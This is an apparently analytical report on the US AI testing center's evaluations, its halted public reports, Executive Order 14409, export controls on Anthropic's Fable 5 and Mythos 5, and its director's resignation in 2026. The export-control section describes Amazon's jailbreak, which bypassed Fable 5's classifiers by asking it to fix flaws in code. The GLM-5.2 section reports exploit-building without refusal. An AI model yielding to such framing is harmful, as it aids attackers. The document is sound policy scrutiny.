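| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
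| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American model in mathematics and did respectably in science, but it fell far behind on three tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking exercises called "capture the flag" challenges. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and the center keeps its tasks private. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and the center used a non-public version.

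The center combined the nine results using item response theory, a method from school testing, with AI models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

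GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 thus corresponds to about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier, with performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The center attributed the difference to the choice of tests, and said it had committed to its own set before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the center could compare them.

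### Criticism of the method

Two weeks later, Brand and Lambert (2026) criticized the evaluation in detail in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, argued that the three weak results explained the large gap in the combined score and that each was open to question. The center had given DeepSeek V4 only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest. Outsiders could not inspect PortBench. The center had also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand pointed to a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, which put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months.

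The center weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, which supports the first part of his argument. If those weights applied to the nine tests that DeepSeek V4 took, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the result, because each was the only test in its field, and PortBench would count for a tenth. Those three tests, one of them partly estimated, would make up half the result.

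His objection to PortBench is weaker. A private test is hard for outsiders to check, but developers are much less likely to have trained a model on its answers, and DeepSeek V4 did worst on the kinds of tests that are hardest to prepare for. The ARC-AGI-2 scoring should not have disadvantaged DeepSeek in particular either, since the center reported all the models' results the same way.

Brand also objected that the center gave every model the same simple software and a fixed budget, instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. The center did this to make the comparison fair, but this setup may have understated what all the models could do. The effect on the gap between them is hard to predict. Nathan Lambert, who runs the newsletter with Brand, agreed that the benchmarks were imperfect but thought the closed models were further ahead than Brand believed.

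### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the administration had told the center to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. His article relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Gizmodo does not name the others.

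The instruction was to pause the public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep evaluating models and sharing the results with other agencies. They attributed the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

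When asked about the story, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. The White House and the center did not immediately respond to Gizmodo. The account of the order therefore depends mostly on the Journal's anonymous sources. Still, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross about it, and Transformer treated it as fact in July.

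The national security concern about Mythos was real, but it may not have been the only motive for stopping the center's reports. The executive order gave the job of measuring models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that the center already did. Stopping the reports would have kept the center from publishing findings that competed with the new group's.

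### The GLM-5.2 report

The center continued testing. On 8 July it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It published the 21-page assessment and a summary on 17 July, while Fall was still director. The summary does not mention the halt (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reveals more than the DeepSeek report about how models can help hackers. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The center tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so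 their scores measure ability rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

The center rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. Z.ai had claimed that the model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%. The center used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. This gives some support to Brand's argument that a model's results depend on whether testers set it up in a way that suits it.

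The safeguard tests had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build attacks without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It resisted hidden instructions of the kind attackers plant in emails and documents well, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks of this type succeeded. The center added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether.

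So either the halt had ended by 17 July, or it had never covered reports like this one, or somebody approved an exception. The simplest explanation is that Chinese models were exempt, because the center kept publishing on them. On 23 July, three days after the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation, the center and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

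But the center's 2026 reports had been about Chinese models before June as well, so the halt may have made little difference to what the public saw. The center published so few of its evaluations that an eleven-week gap between the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports would not have looked strange. If the order had a lasting effect, it was probably on reports about American models that the center might otherwise have released, but nobody outside the government can tell whether any were planned.

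### Secrecy or publication

Cairncross is the named official most closely associated with secrecy, though the public learned the reasons for the halt from anonymous sources. The executive order similarly calls for a classified process to measure cyber abilities and lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A public report can help attackers by showing them which model is best at breaking into software, or which requests a model fails to refuse. An American company can fix a weakness in its model before anyone publishes it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. By this reasoning, the GLM-5.2 report was risky to publish, because it identifies a free model that will help build attacks as long as the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

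However, that information has limited value to a capable attacker, who could download GLM-5.2 and discover the same thing in an afternoon. The center also withheld its most useful material, including its private test questions. UK AISI, the British institute, published results from its own cyber tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so an American halt could not have kept the subject out of public view. Secrecy is easier to justify for an unreleased American model, or for the exact wording of a successful attack, than for overall scores on a model that is already public.

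Budd (2026) argued for publication in his letter of 26 June, also addressed to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He said that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had shown businesses which Chinese products to avoid. He agreed that the government had to protect infrastructure and that the NSA's expertise was essential, but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room to withhold dangerous details.

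Public reports also let readers check companies' claims. DeepSeek and Z.ai both described their models as closer to the American frontier than the center's tests found. Publication lets others correct the center's work too. Brand could trace the eight-month estimate to three tests only because the center had published every score and explained its weighting. Officials who received the same estimate in a classified memo would have had less reason to notice how much it depended on a partly estimated hacking result.

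American companies had been getting much less of this benefit from publication. Transformer examined the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents listed weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American center. The center may have found fewer problems, or may have reported them privately. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is a good argument for publishing at least a summary.

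In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, objected that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had told it to study them and publish "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on the subject, but neither does the DeepSeek V4 report, which came out more than a month before the halt. The June order therefore cannot be the original reason for the omission.

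### Fall's part

Fall's name appears on very little of this work. He could have had only a small role in the DeepSeek evaluation, because the center carried it out in April and the department did not select him until April 23. The agreements came twelve days after his selection. Negotiations with three large companies usually take longer than that, so he probably inherited most of them. His contribution to the announcement was the two general sentences about measurement and scale.

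Neither Gizmodo's summary nor Transformer's article indicates whether Fall helped draft the order to halt the reports, argued against it or simply received it. Budd sent copies of his letter to the secretaries of commerce, the treasury and homeland security, the White House chief of staff and the head of the NSA. He did not list Fall as a recipient, which suggests he didn't think the center's director could reverse the decision.

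Fall's involvement with American models is slightly better documented. Transformer reported that officials briefed him on the technical capabilities of the Anthropic models at the center of a June dispute, and that he held technical meetings with the company and the administration. His office also appears to have tested one of the models shortly before it went offline.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is the only model report that the center both completed and published while Fall was in charge. Its title page credits the center and lists no individual names. The report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day it was released. It is not publicly known whether Fall had to press for permission to publish it or had any say in the timing. The center released it on a Friday, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation the following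 Monday.

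## June and July 2026: which agencies decided on frontier models

While Fall was director, the Trump administration made three major decisions about frontier models. It used an executive order to set up a voluntary review of new models, imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market, and opened a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The center led none of this work, but it tested Anthropic's safeguards during the June dispute, so the claim that the administration was sidelining it is only partly right.

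### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before other selected users got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

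The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It calls a model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model" but does not set the threshold. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests that would measure these capabilities and help set the threshold.

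The review is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A power company, for example, could use the model to find and repair weak points in its systems before attackers had a comparable model. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and a public release.

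Most of the work went to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks:

| Task | In charge | Consulted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, White House science adviser, Commerce through NIST | 1 August |
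| Threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA, other War Department officials | 1 August |
| Voluntary review | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, Commerce through NIST | 1 August |

The order does not mention the center, which could take part only through the commerce secretary and NIST's director. The lead agencies had to consult these two officials on the benchmark and the review but were free to ignore their advice. BGR points out that the May draft named only NIST's director, while the signed order added the commerce secretary above him. The change gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal role, but it also put another layer between the center's staff and the agencies designing the tests.

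Published summaries differ on the extent of NIST's role. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST among the agencies responsible for the voluntary review but not the benchmark. The American National Standards Institute's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes NIST in the benchmark work. The institute's reading fits the order's text better, because the list of officials to consult comes before both tasks and applies to both.

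The order is also ambiguous about the NSA's power. It requires agencies to determine the threshold and share their assessments as appropriate, then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. It more naturally means that the director sets the threshold, since the previous sentence uses "determine" for the threshold. The order does not specify who would apply the threshold to an individual model, though the NSA is the obvious candidate.

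The new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not affect the center's biological and chemical tests. Three days later, a presidential memorandum gave the NSA another task similar to the center's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directed the NSA's AI Security Center and several cabinet-level officials to work with industry on the security of advanced AI, which could include joint testing and research. The commerce secretary was not among those officials.

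The research service also identified weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, the threshold could miss dangerous models, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an article on the German technology site heise online, questioned whether companies would feel free to refuse and called them "voluntold". The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department required a license for two models.

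### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak the models, Axios' *They screwed us* reported. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asked why Amazon would do this to a company in which it was a major investor.

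At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter, signed by Lutnick, that required a license for any export or transfer of the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to require a single company to get a license without first writing a rule for everyone. The firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

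The letter barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but it applied to all of them, even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The users affected included the NSA, which had been working with the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

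Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what happened before the letter. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about Fable's release and that the government did not object. Anthropic itself said it had received explicit approval. An administration official replied that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's report, but the source close to the company denied this. Most of these people spoke anonymously and had a side in the dispute, so we cannot tell from their accounts who was at fault.

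Relations were already poor because of the Pentagon dispute. The administration had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after a foreign organization gained access to Mythos. The White House said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without being threatened.

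The technical question was how much Amazon's method would help an attacker. Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

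Anthropic's defense also depended on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, monitor conversations with Fable 5 and block requests that look dangerous. As a safety margin, the company had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. A user could therefore get past a classifier and obtain only the kind of help that defenders use every day, which Anthropic said was the case with Amazon's method. A "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much more serious, and the company said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

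Outside experts gave this account some support. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many cybersecurity specialists who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter with a similar complaint. Officials may have been right that Anthropic was slow to take the warning seriously, but that had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. If other models on the market could do the same things, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool.

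The officials complained, among other things, that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, an odd charge because the order was voluntary. The controls did not strictly contradict the order, which left in place the Commerce Department's existing powers, including export controls. A developer could therefore cooperate with the voluntary review and still lose permission to sell its model.

### The center's tests and the end of the controls

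Axios reported that the following week Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France, while Fall held his technical meetings in Washington. Officials also told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, and that the company had meetings scheduled with the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

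Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect Amazon's method and reported that it blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 would pass any blocked request to the older Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Nextgov put at around 100 organizations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His explanation did not include a technical standard that the model had failed in June and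 now passed.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, computing power for testing, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic was already doing some of this, so the concessions may look larger than they were.

Anthropic described the center's role in one sentence of its announcement, writing that the center's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic wanted its customers back, so it had a strong reason to report the result favorably. The center did not publish its findings, so readers cannot compare them with Anthropic's description.

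If the sentence is accurate, the center's experts thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the experts' opinion makes the decision to impose the controls harder to defend on technical grounds. Anthropic does not say when the center tested these earlier safeguards. The company had worked with the US government to test them before Fable's release, most likely through the center, with which it had a testing agreement. If the center did test them then, officials had access to an expert opinion when Jassy called and either did not ask for it or were not persuaded by it. If the test came later, it could only have helped to end the controls.

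Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to require action. It proposed four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests were right. Writing such a standard would suit CAISI, which is part of NIST, but Anthropic was drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

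Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said that it undercut global safety and governance. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off policy was no longer tenable.

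### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. AI tools can find flaws quickly, but people still have to confirm that each one is real, decide which are most urgent and get repairs to those who need them. Organizations may also waste time scanning the same software. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws from across industries, coordinates the checking and ranks the results. It then sends information on threats and repairs to government and private defenders, according to the White House announcement (2026).

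Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, is an important part of the work. CyberScoop explained that many commercial products contain such code but few companies document where. In 2021, hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and finding and fixing all the affected software took months.

The Gold Eagle initiative carries out the June executive order. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, traces the initiative to section 2(d) of the order, which required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days. The announcement names the Treasury, Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War, but not the Commerce Department. Сизов and 张 both list Commerce as a participant, and both wrongly describe Gold Eagle as a new executive order.

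PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported CNBC's observation that the center was not among the agencies named. The observation was correct, but it is weaker evidence of a decline than it seems, because the White House had left out the whole Commerce Department and had chosen the agencies six weeks earlier, in the June order. Gold Eagle is also mainly meant to get software repaired, while the center mainly tests AI models. NIST's absence is more surprising, because it runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. In June, heise online had noted that the order offered no help to that database, which was already struggling.

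CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle would decide which organizations got early access to new models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had usually chosen their own partners until then, but would need the government's approval under the new system. A White House official denied this, saying "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the denial did not match events, since the administration had just intervened over both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

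The June order supports part of each account. It lets companies and officials choose trusted partners together, but only if the company agrees. But a company that had seen Fable 5 go offline would think carefully before rejecting the government's list. The Gold Eagle announcement doesn't give the clearinghouse the job of choosing partners. If CNBC's source was right, the choice of partners mattered more to the center than the clearinghouse's work on software flaws, because deciding who may safely have a model requires knowing what it can do, and the center's role was to provide that knowledge.

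### The argument over sidelining

Of those who wrote about Fall's resignation, 张 argued most directly that the center was at risk of being marginalized in federal decisions on AI. 张 cited the center's absence from Gold Eagle and said the center had not played a central role in the Anthropic dispute.

The June order is better evidence for this than Gold Eagle. It created a new process for testing models' cyber capabilities, one of the center's main subjects, and put other agencies in charge. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention Commerce, NIST or the center. The center's public reports were halted a week later. Ramkumar told PBS that national security and cybersecurity officials would now play a much bigger role in examining models before release.

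Jassy's call supports the same conclusion. In May, NIST had described the center as industry's main government contact for testing. When Amazon found what it considered a serious weakness in a frontier model, its chief executive called the treasury secretary instead. One call proves little, since the head of a huge company would naturally call a cabinet member in an emergency. But the decision that followed also came from cabinet level and above, and no public account of it mentions advice from the center.

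The center was still doing technical work that companies and officials used. Anthropic named the center among the offices it had worked with over ten weeks as the government developed the approach behind the June order. That suggests the center had some part in the discussions, even though the order did not mention it. Anthropic also cited the center's opinion when it needed to reassure the public about Fable 5, which would have been of little use if nobody respected the center.

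The center had never had the power to approve or block a model, so the administration could not have taken that away. The center lost its position as the natural leader on cyber testing but kept its agreements with companies, its biological and chemical work, and its access to technical meetings. 张 was therefore right that the center did not make the main decisions, but went too far in inferring from this that it had previously been important to them. In the Anthropic case, the center's tests seem to have mattered more for ending the controls than for imposing them.

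The work could also have been divided, since the center leads unclassified evaluations and the June order called for a classified benchmark. Either could have helped the other. On 26 June, Budd proposed something similar when he urged the White House to let the center work alongside the NSA. His letter suggests that even a Republican senator who supported the order's aims did not think the arrangement was secure.

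### Hassabis's proposal for an industry body

On the day of the Gold Eagle announcement, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new organization to test frontier models. He wanted to base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

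Under the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass through it before release in the United States. If the tests found major risks, the organization could also coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the organization running before the end of the year and called the administration's response "very positive" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

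Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted outside testing before release, according to *Behind the Curtain*.

Both 张 and Сизов noted that much of what Hassabis described was already the center's job. His company had agreed only ten weeks earlier to let the center test its models. The important difference was that the organization he proposed could eventually keep an untested model off the American market. It could also draw on the companies' money, while the center relied on a small federal budget.

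But that money would create a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that an organization with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Its certificates might also be unreliable, because the tests are immature and a model can change after it passes.

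They recommend that neutral funders pay for the safety standards and AI companies pay for shared testing tools. Independent institutions would do the evaluations. Their example is a partnership between RAND, a research organization with experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group. They do not propose a role for the federal center, although Tabassi was its first chief technology officer.

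## 20 July 2026: the resignation and the explanations offered

Fall's resignation became public on Monday 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed it that day without giving a reason, and made NIST director Arvind Raman acting head of the center. An unnamed department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. All other explanations for his exit are inferences from other events in Washington that summer.

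### How the news came out

The Daily Signal and Axios each claimed to have broken the news, and it is unclear which article appeared first. The Daily Signal attributed the news to two people familiar with the matter. Its reporter, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, had also covered Fall's selection in April. Axios named Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass as confirming the resignation. Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI standards director Chris Fall departs after brief tenure*, at 3 pm Washington time, that the department had confirmed the departure and that the center was seeking a new leader.

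Axios later added a statement from a second spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, that after Fall's departure Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI" and would also be its acting director. The Daily Signal received the same sentence. Raman was already responsible for the center because it is part of NIST.

A spokesperson for President Trump declined to comment, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz. Quartz, Axios and The Daily Signal do not quote Fall or mention an attempt to reach him.

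Fall's last day is uncertain. Axios wrote that he "is resigning", and MeriTalk, which got its own confirmation from the department, wrote that he "is stepping down". Either phrase could mean that he was still serving a notice period, but Bennet wrote on 21 July that Fall had already left the job. If he served from 23 April, when the department announced his selection, until 20 July, he was director for 88 days.

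The word "resigned" also doesn't establish who made the decision. MeriTalk counts Burns as the first of two directors to resign within three months, although the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to leave. Nobody has reported that officials asked Fall to leave, but a department that wanted to replace him quietly would probably have announced it in much the same words.

### A temporary appointment

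The unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department also expected to announce a new director within weeks.

The claim that the appointment was meant to be temporary soon appeared in several other reports, but all the reports probably go back to one conversation with one official. Quartz credits Axios for the claim, and Bennet credits a department official. Stanciuc puts "always intended to be temporary" in quotation marks, though in the Axios article those words are the reporter's paraphrase.

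Fall's history of filling vacancies makes the official's account plausible, but the department did not mention a short term when it announced his selection in April.

The official's anonymity is also odd. A planned departure is harmless news, and Eichamer, who was already giving reporters a statement on the record, could have added that Fall had completed the temporary assignment he had agreed to. This proves little, because government departments often pass on information anonymously. Still, the department had lost two directors in three months and had an obvious interest in making the second exit look routine.

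Raman became NIST's director on 30 June, 20 days before the resignation became public. If he had been considering candidates for several weeks, as claimed, he must have started almost as soon as he arrived, or even earlier. If so, the department knew by early July that it would need a new director for the center. Axios called the departure "abrupt", which it was for the public, but the people in charge apparently expected it.

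That makes it unlikely that Fall resigned without warning on 20 July, but it does not show that anyone planned his exit in April. The department would also have looked for candidates if Fall had privately given notice in June, or if his superiors had decided to replace him.

A planned exit should also have left more time to prepare. The department had nearly three months to find a successor but did not have one ready. It may have been waiting for Raman, the new NIST director, to choose one, which would be reasonable, but then Fall could have stayed until that happened. The department had still not named a permanent director in December, so the search was probably less advanced in July than the official implied.

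The government restructured the center in June 2025, ten months before Fall's appointment. Bennet writes that Fall took over shortly after the restructuring, which could suggest another reason for a short appointment, since a temporary manager might be useful during a reorganization. The ten-month gap weakens that explanation.

### A new director at NIST

Raman's arrival may have ended Fall's time at the center. New agency heads often want to choose their senior staff, and the Commerce Department had picked Fall in a hurry before Raman took office. Axios, Stanciuc and Quartz all mention how recently Raman had joined NIST, but none reports that he wanted Fall to leave. This explanation is an inference from the dates.

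A personal falling-out between the two men is unlikely. If Raman spent most of his first three weeks looking at candidates, they had almost no time to quarrel before the search began.

More plausibly, Raman's arrival allowed Fall to leave. The department could hand the center to a permanent NIST director who was already responsible for it, and let him choose its next head. This would fit the official's account that the job was temporary, and would explain why Fall left before his successor was ready, since Raman could take charge in the meantime.

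However, Stanciuc points out that the arrangement combined two demanding jobs in one office, and Raman had been at NIST for less than a month. If the department had cared most about continuity, it would have had good reason to ask Fall to stay through the summer, but either it did not ask or he refused.

### The center's loss of influence

Some coverage connected Fall's exit to the center's weak position. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* described the center as "on the sidelines" of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions, citing mainly the center's absence from Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. NDTV did not claim that this was why Fall resigned, and it reported that the administration had not disclosed a reason.

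Fall's own standing is a better test of this explanation than the center's place in one program. On 18 June Axios described who was running AI policy after two White House advisers had stepped back or prepared to leave. It had entries for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Fall appeared in one sentence of Lutnick's entry, as the person holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit.

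Sources told Axios that Lutnick had once been out of favor, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his department's responsibilities. The export controls on Anthropic restored his standing, and a senior administration official praised him for "fixing a problem". So the Commerce Department was gaining influence that June through its power to restrict exports, not through the center's tests. Fall could reasonably have found that discouraging, but he could also have been pleased that his boss was suddenly central to AI policy and had sent him to handle the technical side.

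The center's tests had still played a part in the Anthropic dispute, and its prospects in Congress were improving. A 269-page draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That is more than six times its 2026 funding. The bill would also require frontier developers to hire private auditors for regular audits, and the center would license those auditors, which would give it real power over who checks the companies. Someone who wanted to build up the center therefore had more reason to stay in July than in April, although the bill's chances were doubtful and a director tired of waiting for authority might not have stayed for it.

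The dates also count against Gold Eagle as the cause. The White House announced it on 14 July, six days before the resignation became public. If Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, then by 14 July the department was already expecting Fall to leave. The June executive order and the halt to the center's public reports came early enough to have influenced him. But Fall stayed almost six weeks after news of the halt, and nobody has reported that he complained about it or threatened to leave.

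### Disagreement over policy

Stanciuc presents Fall's resignation against the background of a fight within the administration over AI oversight, which had repeatedly delayed efforts to formalize the government's testing role. But he cites nobody who connects that fight to Fall's decision.

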